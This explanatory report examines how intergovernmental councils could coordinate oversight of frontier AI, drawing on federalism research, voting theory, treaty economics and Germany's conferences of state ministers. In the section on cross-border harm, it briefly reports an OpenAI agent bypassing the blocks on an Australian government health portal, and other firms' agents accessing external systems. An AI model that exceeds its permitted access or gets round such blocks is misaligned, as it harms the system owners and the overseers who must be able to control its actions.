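# Intergovernmental councils for coordinating multilateral oversight of frontier AI

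## What an intergovernmental council is, and why one is proposed for frontier AI

An intergovernmental council is a standing forum in which ministers, senior officials or regulators from several governments prepare, make or carry out joint decisions. Federal countries use such councils to align policy between their regions, and bank supervisors and drug regulators run international ones. Governments are now considering something similar for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. In September 2026, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN member states to explore an institution that could, among other tasks, convene governments when models cross set capability thresholds.

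A council is attractive because governments can start one without signing a treaty or giving up any power. But those same features cause problems, because members who keep their power can block decisions, and a council with little staff of its own may have to ask the companies it oversees what their models can do.

### Members and purposes

Much of the research on such bodies comes from federations. Behnke and Mueller (2017), in *The purpose of intergovernmental councils*, compared Australia, Canada, Germany, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They define a council as a body of leading executive politicians and senior civil servants from some or all of a country's governments. The central government may or may not have a seat. The definition excludes legislators and companies, although the international council of drug regulators gave companies a seat.

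Councils differ in how much permanent organization they have. The least organized only meet at more or less regular intervals. Others have a professional secretariat and a building, as the Swiss cantons do in Berne, and publish minutes, statements and reports. This difference matters for AI because someone has to read test results in the months between meetings.

Behnke and Mueller distinguish four purposes a government may have in using an intergovernmental council. It may seek influence, by pressing others towards a policy it favours. It may want to protect its autonomy, by keeping others out of decisions it regards as its own. It may want coordination, which covers joint decisions or joint action, including ways to prevent and settle conflicts. Or it may want only to exchange information. In AI, these purposes might lead a government to use a council to push others towards mandatory testing,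 to keep foreign evaluators away from its own laboratories, to agree on a common test, or to learn what another country's testers found.

A council's charter does not settle which purpose prevails. Behnke and Mueller infer a council's purpose from its members' goals and actions, so one council can include both governments that want a common rule and governments that want to prevent one. They also expected that members whose interests overlap little would at best exchange information, which is a reason for modest hopes for a council on AI. And they limit their findings to peaceful, democratic and economically developed countries, where governments can expect one another to respect a constitution. The United States and China share no constitution, court or treasury. The definition of a council applies easily enough to international politics, but it would take a separate argument to show that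 an international council could match the good record of some federal ones.

### Treaties, agencies and scientific panels

"An international body for AI" can mean a treaty, a council, an agency or a scientific panel. A treaty is an agreement that binds states under international law. It may create a council, as the UN climate convention created its conference of the parties, but councils such as the G7 and the G20 have no founding treaty. An international agency has its own mandate and staff, and some agencies have inspectors. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A scientific panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assesses the evidence and leaves the response to governments.

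Two surveys help to place a council among the proposals for AI. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the possible functions into four models:

- a commission that builds scientific consensus on opportunities and risks;
- a governance organisation that sets standards, helps states to apply them and perhaps monitors compliance;
- a collaborative that develops advanced AI or widens access to it;
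- a safety project that gives researchers computing power and access to models.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, uses a finer classification. Its seven models are scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and the distribution of benefits. A council belongs mainly under political consensus and policy coordination. In Ho and colleagues' scheme, it resembles the governance organisation but lacks the power to monitor. The review collects 49 proposals for new AI institutions, and enforcement agencies modelled on the IAEA are especially common. Writers who want political consensus have mostly preferred to put AI on the agenda of existing forums.

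The case for starting with a council is that monitoring is hard to agree on. Ho and colleagues describe three levels of monitoring. States can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement; an international body can check whether countries have adopted the right rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering; or inspectors can visit large data centres. Ho and colleagues argue that consensus may become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. Current proposals do not clearly separate these levels. The Turkish outlet Anews, in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), reported that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. However, one of the three tasks in the leaders' text is convening states, which does not require inspectors.

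### What oversight of frontier AI would consist of

The leaders' call includes most of the components of a complete scheme: tests before deployment, sufficient access for independent evaluators, common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and a meeting of states when a model crosses a threshold. It leaves out two others. It does not specify the thresholds, as the Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and it leaves open what the states would decide when they meet.

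A council cannot send officers into a laboratory or fine a company, so each function is divided between what the council does and what others must do. In the European Union, some of the tasks in the right-hand column fall under EU law.

| Function | What a council could decide | What only national law can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Which dangerous capabilities to test for, under what conditions, and how to present results | A developer's duty to run the tests before release |
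| Access for evaluators | Who counts as qualified, what minimum access they need, and whether members accept one another's findings | The right to examine an unreleased model, and penalties for refusal |
| Incident reports | A common form, a severity scale, a deadline and a contact point in each country | A developer's duty to report, and penalties for silence |
| Capability thresholds | The test result at which special precautions begin | The legal consequences for a company whose model reaches it |
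| What follows a crossing | A joint recommendation, or a plan that members agreed beforehand | An order to delay, restrict or withdraw the model |

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) explains that common tests are difficult because the same model can yield different conclusions under different risk categories, benchmarks and adversarial exercises. Two governments can therefore test one model competently and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. Access is another difficulty, because companies have the most direct knowledge of how they trained and tested a model, and outsiders can rarely tell from a company's statements whether it has fully applied its safeguards.

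National arrangements are least developed for incident reporting. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself, and contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. Praise for any one country's rules would therefore deserve caution, but the finding of widespread weakness is less suspect because the sample includes China.

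Other fields have solved parts of this problem. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to the International Health Regulations, which require states to report certain signals within a fixed time, and to the IAEA's standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, which keeps governments from having to argue over terms during an emergency. A council could agree on both for AI, but they would work only if national authorities learn of incidents.

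Thresholds matter most. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute to a common fund to avert a catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when the players do not know where the catastrophic threshold lies or what crossing it would bring, even if they prefer to cooperate and understand the stakes. Each player expects the others to contribute too little, and so holds back. A council that fixed a threshold in advance could at least tell its members when the others intend to act. But the danger may not begin at that threshold, and a badly placed one might make members feel safe when they are not.

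Mengesha proposes a registry in which laboratories, cloud providers and government agencies file "if-then" plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do in response, and what resources they would commit. An independent panel would write the scenarios that the plans address, and the registry would check for gaps between the plans. Mengesha argues that such openness might improve coordination substantially even without legal commitments. This is plausible for governments that want to cooperate but don't know one another's intentions. It is less convincing where a government or company has decided that it gains by staying vague, a motive that Mengesha also describes.

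### Why governments look to coordination

Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, counted 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China in 2025, and found that industry produced more than 90% of all notable models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, uses a different sample of 164 frontier models from the same year and puts China ahead, with 79 models to the United States' 68. The two countries together account for about 90% of that sample.

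The number of companies involved depends on where one draws the frontier. The same paper's concentration index stays near 500, a low value, when calculated by developer, but exceeds 5,000 when calculated by country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, describes frontier systems as increasingly concentrated among a small number of organisations. A council would deal with only a handful of firms if it oversaw just the strongest models, and with many if its remit were wider, though most of those would still be under two governments.

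Computing power is more concentrated. The United States held 67% of identified AI data-centre capacity in 2024, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). A government elsewhere can regulate how companies sell a model at home, but it cannot inspect a data centre in Texas. A council would therefore give most potential members some say over decisions they do not currently control. The United States seems to have less reason to join, since it would mostly be sharing influence it already has. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists dominance by technologically advanced countries among the obstacles to fair participation, and a council would not remove that dominance.

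Harm from frontier AI can cross borders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed the blocks on an Australian government portal for health statistics, and the company emailed the responsible agency 84 days after the first access, according to Tom's Hardware in *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing external systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Ho and colleagues had argued three years earlier that a state's own rules may fail to protect even its own territory when people can use a model across borders and accidents and misuse cross them too.

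Governments also fear acting alone. A government that makes its developers slow down bears most of the cost, while every country shares the benefit of fewer accidents. Opponents of regulation already cite national competitiveness, according to Ho and colleagues, who expect such pressure to grow as the technology improves. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", Asianet Newsable reported in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). *Who Can Say No?* (2026) finds no single centre of control over frontier AI, and reports that leading laboratories have also said they cannot solve the problem alone.

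Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to starting with coordination because a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He argued that the European Union and the United States could hold leading developers to account now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer intrusion, cash.ch reported in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. This is a strong argument against waiting for a treaty, but a weaker one against a council that helps national authorities apply existing laws, provided governments do not use the council's deliberations as a reason to postpone enforcement.

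### Deadlock, capture and executive dominance

Deadlock is a failure to decide, or to change an outdated decision, even though most members want to. Its most severe form is what the political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the joint-decision trap, in which members keep a poor policy because none will give up its veto. A council can escape deadlock by agreeing on very little. *International AI Institutions* notes the worry that a forum with very broad membership will move slowly and then reach only a lowest common denominator, an agreement no more demanding than its most reluctant member accepts. A small club decides faster, but Ho and colleagues caution that it may then struggle to enlist the countries it left out, and for AI the difficult case is China.

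Capture needs a stricter definition than it has in everyday use. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, whom the New Rambler Review quotes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, require that regulation turn away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, that it do so consistently or repeatedly, and that the industry's own intent and action cause this. By this definition, neither a company's participation in a council nor a single lenient rule proves capture. In a panel discussion reported by The Regulatory Review, Carpenter also stressed the difference between capture and mere influence. The distinction matters for AI because a council needs the companies' technical knowledge. A company that prefers no rules would also not always need capture, since developers may continue their work if the council fails to act and no national law applies.

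Executive dominance is inherent in intergovernmental councils: governments and their officials make the decisions, while parliaments learn of them late or not at all. Behnke and Mueller write that "elite behaviour" essentially shapes relations between governments, even where parliaments or voters also have some influence. A few officials who know one another can settle a technical question quickly in private, but that privacy makes it hard for anyone else to see who gave way to whom, or to which company.

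The issue is familiar from regulatory networks, in which national regulators agree on common standards without a treaty and apply them under their own law. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter noted in *The Accountability of Government Networks* that some observers think these networks could allow cooperation without a central bureaucracy. According to Slaughter (2004), critics most often object that the networks consist of unelected technocrats.

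Seven cases supply evidence on deadlock, capture and executive dominance. Germany's conferences of state ministers show a council in favourable conditions, since Germany was the only one of the seven countries in Behnke and Mueller's comparison where coordination and exchange of information outweighed influence and autonomy. Supervision of the EU's AI Act adds a binding law on AI that several authorities have to apply together. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision adds sovereign states. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* points out that national regulators supervise international banks and that no global authority does. The council of drug regulators and drug companies is the hardest test for capture because the regulated industry helps to write the standards. The network of government AI institutes, which test advanced models, is the existing body most similar to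 a council for frontier AI. United Nations bodies and their rivals, including an organisation that China launched, offer evidence on broad membership and on competition between forums. The 2026 agreements between governments and AI companies are included because the companies themselves signed them.

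## When many governments can agree by consensus

Governments often avoid voting even where the rules allow it. In a database of international environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the decision rules written into treaties but 79% of those that members followed in practice, as Hovi and Sprinz (2006) report in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*. Under unanimity every member must vote in favour, while under consensus a decision passes if no member formally objects. Consensus lets a doubtful government stay silent instead of voting yes, but under either rule a single government can block a decision. A council on frontier AI would probably also decide by consensus, whatever its charter said about voting.

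### What unanimity protects and what it costs

The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) make the classic case for unanimity in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. Under majority rule, any member may end up in the minority and bear costs without any claim to compensation. If every member has to agree, each can refuse such a loss, so its expected cost from the group's decisions is zero, as the preceding chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, puts it.

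A measure can win unanimous support without directly benefiting everyone, because the winners can pay the losers. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a factory whose smoke damages nearby houses. Everyone could agree to a tax on the householders that helps the factory's owner pay for cleaner equipment. The householders pay because the factory is already polluting and its owner can veto any change that leaves the business worse off.

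That is one way to understand the objection of the political scientist Rae (1975), who argued that a universal right of consent is impossible and that people remain vulnerable to the authority of others under any rule. The householders never consented to the smoke, and a government that fears harm from another country's AI models is in a similar position, because its council veto protects it from new rules but not from the models.

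Reaching agreement also takes time and effort, even when everyone stands to gain. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain that an agreement creates a surplus, and each party hides how much it wants the deal to get a larger share. Each party has good reason to bargain this way, but the effort is wasted for the group. Under unanimity, the most stubborn member can hold out for the entire surplus.

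People are less likely to hold out when a decision requires slightly less than unanimous consent. Some municipalities grant an exception to their building rules unless 20% of the neighbouring owners protest. A stubborn owner will probably accept an offer of compensation, because he can't count on enough others joining his protest. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that 80% consent is much easier to obtain than 100%.

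Their general rule balances the two costs. Let k be the number of members, out of N, who must agree to a decision. The cost of decisions that go against a member, C(k), falls as k rises and reaches zero at N. The cost of reaching a decision, D(k), rises with k, steeply near N. A rational founder would choose the k that minimizes C(k) + D(k).

A group whose members differ sharply would struggle with the bargaining that near-unanimity requires, but its members fear one another too much to accept a looser voting rule. Buchanan and Tullock infer that such a group should take on fewer joint tasks. For a council that included both the United States and China, this is a reason to start with a narrow remit, such as a shared incident form, before taking on anything that affects the pace of AI development.

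### How the same rule can become a trap

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) tried to explain why the European Community neither grew into a federation nor fell apart. He attributed this to a pattern that he and his colleagues had first observed in the joint programmes of Germany's federal government and the Länder, the German states. The pattern arises when central decisions depend directly on the agreement of the member governments and that agreement must be unanimous or nearly so. Scharpf thought the first condition tends to lead to the second. When a small group of governments makes uniform rules for itself, a cautious member will prefer unanimity even if it could win today's vote, because it might lose the next one.

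The effect of a unanimity rule depends on what happens if the members fail to agree, known as the default rule. When governments are founding a joint body, failure leaves each free to go its own way. A government joins only if it expects to do better than it would alone, or if others pay it to join, so the original agreement is likely to benefit everyone. Once leaving has become impossible or very difficult, failure to agree means that the existing common policy continues. That policy becomes less suitable as circumstances change, but it stays in force as long as one member prefers it to the alternatives. Members may also have given up the right to deal with the problem on their own, in which case neither the group nor its members can act.

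The Community's agricultural policy developed in this way. France wanted access to the German market for its farmers and Germany wanted to keep its high farm prices, so the governments opened the market and guaranteed prices far above the world level. Farmers produced surpluses that the Community had to buy. By 1984 the policy cost 16.5 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account), or 65% of the Community's spending. Germany had insisted on the high prices and, like everyone else, had badly underestimated what they would cost. By the time it found out, it could not change the policy without the consent of those who benefited. According to Scharpf, even the limited adjustments of 1984 required a British threat to leave and the policy's looming bankruptcy.

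Governments could escape the trap by giving up their vetoes, but Scharpf found that even those most in favour of European integration hedged about doing so. The reluctant ones preferred to accept a policy compromise they disliked rather than lose control over later decisions. He therefore defines the trap as an arrangement that tends to produce worse policy than a unitary government with similar resources could, but in which every participant with the power to change the arrangement would be worse off after any small change.

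How badly unanimity works also depends on how members deal with one another. Scharpf distinguishes three decision styles:

- In *problem solving*, members pursue a common goal and will accept some sacrifice for it. The group's final sanction is to exclude a member that refuses.
- In *bargaining*, each member looks after itself and agrees only if it does at least as well as without an agreement. Members win one another over with incentives.
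- In *confrontation*, the strongest member or coalition tries to impose its will by power and coercion.

When decisions must be unanimous, confrontation favours members who oppose change, because those who want change need their votes. The exception is a member that can credibly threaten to leave, as Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher did. Bargaining is more robust, but each government will accept no less than it receives under the present policy, so any government that would lose from a reform must be compensated. Scharpf describes three situations in which compensation fails: the loss has no price, as with a loss of sovereignty; nobody knows who will lose or how much; or the members are sharing out losses without realising that they all stand to lose.

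Problem solving would produce the best policy, but it requires trust, which is hard to build because an honest disagreement about the goal can look like a betrayal of that goal. Scharpf expected groups to return to bargaining. He thought a shared sense of vulnerability could prevent this, and cited the smaller European states, which found it easier to agree at home because they felt vulnerable.

Scharpf's theory does not cover one-off negotiations, associations that members can easily leave, or groups in which a majority or a dominant member could still overrule the rest. A new council on frontier AI would be easy to leave, and its members would keep their national powers, so it would not start out in the trap. Its early problem would more likely be weak agreements. The council could fall into the trap later if national laws and companies' procedures came to rely on its common test and a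 government that did well under the old version refused to update it. AI models change quickly, so a test could go out of date soon after the council adopts it.

### Whoever sets the default decides

What governments can agree on depends heavily on the default, as an example shows. Five governments want AI companies to test their models before release. Their preferred levels of strictness are 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale that starts at 0. Each accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its preferred level as the default is. The table shows the range that each would accept under three defaults.

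| Government's wish | Default 0 (no testing) | Default 7 | Default 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 10 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 10 |
| 5 | 0 to 10 | 3 to 7 | 0 to 10 |
| 6 | 0 to 12 | 5 to 7 | 2 to 10 |
| 8 | 0 to 16 | 7 to 9 | 6 to 10 |
| **All five agree on** | **0 to 2** | **only 7** | **6 to 10** |
| **Four of five agree on** | **0 to 6** | **5 to 7** | **2 to 10** |

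If there is no testing to begin with, the five governments can agree unanimously on a strictness of 2 at most, although four of them want 3 or more. If only four votes were needed, the group could go up to 6.

Now suppose a strictness of 7 applies unless the governments agree otherwise. Four of them want to relax it, but the government that wants 8 refuses, so 7 stays in place. The consensus rule that limited the group to 2 now keeps it at 7. Deciding by a four-fifths majority, which allowed stricter testing in the earlier case, would now let the other four lower the strictness to 5.

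If governments are left with no common rule when they fail to agree, unanimity limits the group to what its least ambitious member will accept. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious programme. He assumed that governments decide by unanimity, act rationally and care only about their own gains. Hovi and Sprinz point out that he also assumed governments go their separate ways if they fail to agree. If an existing common rule stays in force instead, the governments that like that rule have the advantage, however strict it is. For example, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed economic sanctions after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but once the sanctions were in force, any permanent member could veto their removal.

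But the government that wants 1 would never agree to a default of 7 if it could foresee the result, so a strict default usually has to come from outside the negotiations. When Scharpf revised his theory in 2006, he still considered it valid for decisions that governments must make jointly, but conceded that he had neglected the decisions that European courts and the European Commission can make without the governments.

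*De-Constitutionalization and Majority Rule* (Scharpf, 2016) describes how a court decision changed the starting point for negotiations between European governments. In the late 1970s, the European Court of Justice's Cassis ruling led to a system in which member states had to recognise one another's product rules. The Commission used the ruling to promote the Single European Act of 1986, which extended majority voting. Even governments with little enthusiasm for free markets came to prefer common standards to the uncertainty of what judges might impose, so they reached an agreement.

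### The arithmetic of numbers

The five governments in the example know one another's wishes, but in practice whoever drafts a proposal can only estimate how likely each member is to accept it. If each of n members has a 0.95 probability of accepting and decides independently, the probability that all accept is 0.95ⁿ. That is 77% for five members, 44% for 16, and about one in 20,000 for the 193 members of the United Nations. For a draft to have an even chance among 193 states, each would have to be 99.6% likely to accept.

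Agreement is much more likely if a few members may refuse. Some of Germany's conferences of state ministers require only 13 of 16 votes. Under that rule, a decision passes if no more than three members refuse, which has a probability of 99%. By this calculation, nearly all of the difficulty comes from letting the last three members block a decision.

However, allied governments tend to accept or refuse together rather than independently. If the 16 members form two blocs of eight and each bloc has a 95% chance of accepting, all 16 accept 90% of the time, about twice as often as when each government decides independently. But the chance of getting at least 13 votes falls to 90% too, because one bloc can withhold eight. Requiring 13 votes instead of all 16 therefore helps when a few members refuse separately, but not when half of them refuse together, which is the more likely problem for a council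 that contains rival powers.

The probability of acceptance can also change. A chair can rewrite a draft until the objections stop, which is how a body with 193 members reaches agreement, though the final text often has less substance. Members behave differently under different decision rules. A government that knows the others cannot proceed without it has a reason to refuse at first and see what they offer, as Buchanan and Tullock's stubborn property owner would.

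### Why a government might stay outside

A veto matters only to a government that has joined, and governments can have a reason to stay out. Barrett writes in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that all countries gain if they all protect a shared resource, but each gains even more if only the others do. Nobody can force a country to join a treaty, and members can leave.

Suppose that each of ten countries could slow down risky AI development, and that a country that does so loses 3.5 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. No country will act alone, since it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten act, each gains 10 and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5. But a country that drops out while the other nine continue gains 9 and loses nothing.

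The group shrinks until it has four members. Each gains only 0.5, but if one left, the other three would lose by continuing and would stop, so each has a reason to stay. Together, the ten countries gain 26 of a possible 65. If the cost rises to 9.5, all ten have to take part for anyone to gain, so all ten stay, but each gains only 0.5. An agreement can therefore include every country and achieve very little.

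Barrett (1994) also found, in two more elaborate models, that when many countries share a resource, agreements that no third party can enforce hardly improve on what the countries would do separately. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) showed that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem: three can be too many for some problems, while 200 can be few enough for others. In 2000, the economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson extended the argument to bargaining in general. Even without transaction costs, too few parties may take part when each is free to stay away and still benefit from the result.

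The number of countries that sign a treaty is therefore weak evidence of its effect. About 150 countries signed the 1992 conventions on climate change and biological diversity, and the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, asked whether these only committed governments to what they would have done anyway.

How far this applies to frontier AI depends on what a council offers. Restraint in development benefits members and outsiders alike, so governments have a motive to leave it to others. But a council can reserve test results, incident warnings and access to evaluators for its members. A council that began with these would give governments a reason to join, although a country with its own developers might already have most of this information.

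### Which favourable conditions frontier AI meets

The theory suggests that parties reach consensus more easily when they are few or form groups, share the same facts, expect to deal with one another repeatedly, can link issues and compensate one another for consenting, have a chair who drafts the proposals, and would all find failure to agree unpleasant. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

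A frontier AI council does best on the number of parties, because two countries produce most frontier models and not every other government's refusal would matter. Underdal later restricted his law to parties whose participation is indispensable, and Hovi and Sprinz note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force without the United States. A council could adopt a common test without a small state, but it could not limit frontier development without the United States and China. Those two could still be hard to reconcile. Buchanan and Tullock expected negotiators to be more stubborn when unsure of one another's wishes and bargaining skills.

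Uncertainty can also help governments agree. *How to circumvent parochial interests without excluding stake-holders* (Gehring, 2004) argues that even purely self-interested governments will exchange reasons as long as they don't know how a problem affects them, because threats cannot settle a question of fact. Once they know their interests, they go back to bargaining. Governments can't yet tell which capabilities will prove most dangerous or who will be ahead in five years, so joint research on testing is a promising task for a council. It would be wise for governments to agree on procedures before the results show which of them would have to slow down.

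Experiments that Mengesha cites suggest that not knowing where the danger begins has the opposite effect. Shared tests would help if governments accepted one another's results.

Repeated dealings allow governments to reward cooperation and punish cheating. Scharpf refers to the computer tournaments of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which a strategy of returning like for like drove out others. He adds that repeated dealings make self-interested parties reliable without giving them a common purpose. This works only if each side can observe what the other did and cares enough about the future. Governments can check whether a partner has delivered a test report, but they can hardly check whether it has hidden a training run. If a government expects that the first country with a much stronger AI system will keep its lead permanently, it has little reason to value later rounds.

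Linking issues has helped most where governments already share many agreements. Gehring explains that an EU member will accept a decision that harms it because it cannot reject the rules for the banana market, for example, and remain in the Union. Payments can also isolate a reluctant government. According to Hovi and Sprinz, when EU members negotiated limits on emissions from large power plants in the 1980s, Britain lost its allies as other members compensated them, and it eventually gave way.

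An AI council could offer computing power or access to models to governments that have neither. But all three of Scharpf's obstacles to compensation exist between the United States and China. The two have no agreed way to value military advantage, neither can estimate how much restraint would hurt it later, and both may lose in a race. They also share no membership like the EU's through which gains elsewhere could make up for a loss on AI.

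Even under unanimity, a skilled chair can influence the outcome through the order of votes, which Hovi and Sprinz show may decide the result. Suppose that two groups both prefer either of two reforms to no change, but one wants the strict version and the other the mild one. The group that prefers the second version put to a vote can veto the first, knowing that the other group will then accept the second rather than no change. The chair can choose only among proposals that everyone prefers to the default, so it has little influence when these range only from 0 to 2. Governments without frontier developers of their own, such as Finland and Norway, seem more acceptable as chairs, since Washington would hardly trust a Chinese chair, or Beijing an American one.

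The biggest obstacle to consensus on frontier AI is the default, meaning what happens if governments fail to agree. States and companies carry on as before, which suits those whose consent is most necessary. The table's last column shows how much could change if failure led to an outcome nobody wanted. With a default of 10, which is stricter than any of the five governments would like, they could all agree on 6 or more, and the unanimity rule would prevent them from going lower.

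Large markets might create a milder version of this pressure by law. If several of them each required their own tests before a model could go on sale, developers and their governments might come to prefer one common test, much as European governments came to prefer common product standards. Members could also write a strict default into a council's founding agreement, such as a testing threshold that tightens every year unless they renew it. They would probably find this easiest to accept at the start, before they knew whose models it would affect. A serious accident would also make carrying on as before less attractive, but only after the harm had occurred.

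## Germany's conferences of state ministers

Germany's 16 Länder share a constitution, a currency, a constitutional court and a handful of political parties, and none of them can leave. A council of ministers ought to do well in these conditions, and the German conferences mostly have. Their record helps to distinguish what good procedure achieved from what the conditions made possible.

### How the conferences work

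The Länder run 18 conferences of ministers, each for one field such as policing, finance or the environment, and a conference of state premiers for matters that span several fields or are especially important politically. The political scientists Yvonne Hegele and Nathalie Behnke described the system in their 2017 article *Horizontal coordination in cooperative federalism*. Some conferences are older than the Federal Republic, which was founded in 1949. The constitution does not provide for them, and the Länder take part voluntarily. The chair rotates every year or two. In some conferences the secretariat moves with it, which treats the Länder as equals but reduces continuity.

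Each Land has one vote, so Bremen, with about 700,000 people, counts as much as North Rhine-Westphalia, with about 18 million. Resolutions bind governments politically, but courts cannot enforce them.

Officials do most of the work of the conferences. *Die Landesministerkonferenzen und der Bund* (Hegele and Behnke 2013) describes how an item usually proceeds. Permanent and temporary working groups prepare it, then senior officials negotiate it and recommend a decision. Before the ministers meet as a group, they meet by party, with Social Democrats in the "A" round and Christian Democrats in the "B" round. Ministers often also hold a confidential "fireside talk" without their officials. If one Land rejects a draft, the others usually keep negotiating.

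A recent plan to modernise public administration followed a similar path, but with the federal chancellor taking part. In a resolution on 18 June 2025, the chancellor and the state premiers promised a joint agenda by December. A working group on state modernisation drafted it, and the heads of government adopted the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (2025) on 4 December. The following March, Kießling (2026) presented the resulting tasks to the department heads who prepare federal and state IT policy. The federal government's first progress report, published in June (Bundesregierung, 2026), gave target dates for the agreed measures, many of them by the end of 2026. Less than six months from mandate to resolution is quick for 17 governments, but it would be slow for a council that had to respond to a new AI model. In this case, the governments also report on their own progress.

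### What ministers use them for

German scholars long saw the conferences as a defence against the federal government, which would have no excuse to take over if the Länder coordinated their own policies. Hegele and Behnke doubted this after analysing the conferences' resolutions and finding that they involved the federal government far more than expected. The federal government had a formal vote in four of the 18 conferences and none in nine. The rules and websites of the other five did not make clear whether it had one.

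For the 2017 article they interviewed 13 senior civil servants from state and federal ministries and compared three conferences.

| | Interior | Finance | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | Largely the Länder, especially over policing | Shared with the federal government | Shared with the federal government |
| Ministers by party, autumn 2016 | 8 Christian Democrats, 8 Social Democrats | 5 Christian Democrats, 7 Social Democrats, 3 Greens, 1 Left | 2 Christian Democrats, 4 Social Democrats, 10 Greens |
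| Federal minister | Guest without a vote | Guest without a vote | Member with a vote |
| Decision rule in 2016 | Unanimity, with dissent in the minutes | Plurality (unanimity before 1970) | Unanimity, usually including the federal minister |
| Effort to protect the Länder's powers | Very strong | None | None |

The officials in all three conferences described their basic work as exchanging information and coordinating. Ministers find out whether a bill has enough support before risking a vote, and they compare notes on how to carry out federal laws, which is mainly the Länder's job. Only the interior ministers felt a need to defend their powers, and they have the most to defend because policing belongs to the Länder but the federal government has more money for it.

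Party politics mattered less than Hegele and Behnke had expected. The interior ministers sought compromise as much as the other ministers did, even though an even split between two rival parties was expected to make it hard. Parties organised the talks through separate pre-meetings but did not determine the outcomes. One reason is that most ministers belong to coalition governments and bring their partners' views to the talks. The division of powers between the Länder and the federal government explained more of the differences between conferences than party politics did.

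The federal environment minister can also cite a unanimous resolution in cabinet against colleagues who speak for industry, and other ministers can cite it to a Land that later deviates from it. Officials responsible for AI safety might likewise cite a council's resolution against their own trade or defence ministries. The environment conference can also act without the agreement of the federal minister, its most powerful member. The text then states that the ministers of the Länder have decided, instead of the conference as a whole. An AI council could use similar wording when the United States or China declined to join a decision, although a resolution on frontier models would lose much of its effect without them.

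This evidence has limits. The interviewees were responsible for the conferences in their own ministries and may have judged them favourably. Hegele and Behnke treated the comparison as a test of plausibility. They did the interviews in 2016, when every minister came from a party that the others were used to governing with.

### From one veto to four

Until September 2026, a single state interior minister could block a resolution. Berliner Zeitung's *Innenministerkonferenz schafft Einstimmigkeitsprinzip ab* explains that a resolution passed if no Land voted against it, even if some abstained. Germans call this rule unanimity, but it was closer to consensus. It dated from 1954, according to Deutschlandfunk's *IMK gibt Einstimmigkeitsprinzip bei Beschlüssen auf* (2026). It was meant to make ministers compromise instead of insisting on everything they wanted. The rule was workable because, as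 taz's *Innenminister ändern Beschlussfähigkeit* describes, a minister with reservations could put a statement in the minutes and let the resolution pass.

Other conferences also allow recorded dissent. Under the rules of the Europaministerkonferenz, the conference of ministers for European affairs, a Land that disagrees with a decision but does not want to prevent it may have its view recorded. This lets a government object without vetoing the decision or pretending to agree. It also means that a resolution may be called "unanimous" even though a Land does not intend to act on it, so anyone who wants to know what a council has agreed needs to read the minutes.

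Some conferences had dropped the single veto much earlier. The finance ministers did so around 1970. The premiers followed in 2004, when they began to accept 13 of 16 votes, and by 2013 the education and consumer-protection ministers also accepted 13 votes on some matters. Thirteen votes is 81%, close to the 80% consent that Buchanan and Tullock thought much easier to obtain than unanimity. Under this rule, it takes four Länder to block a resolution.

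The Länder have kept their vetoes over the decisions that could harm them most. The education ministers' rules, in a January 2025 text, still require unanimity for measures that create necessary uniformity in education, affect state budgets, set up joint institutions or concern the conference itself (Bildungsministerkonferenz, 2025). Other decisions need thirteen votes. The Europaministerkonferenz likewise requires unanimity for budgets and for changes to its rules. Governments on an AI council would probably insist on unanimity for similar decisions and accept majority voting for reports and technical recommendations.

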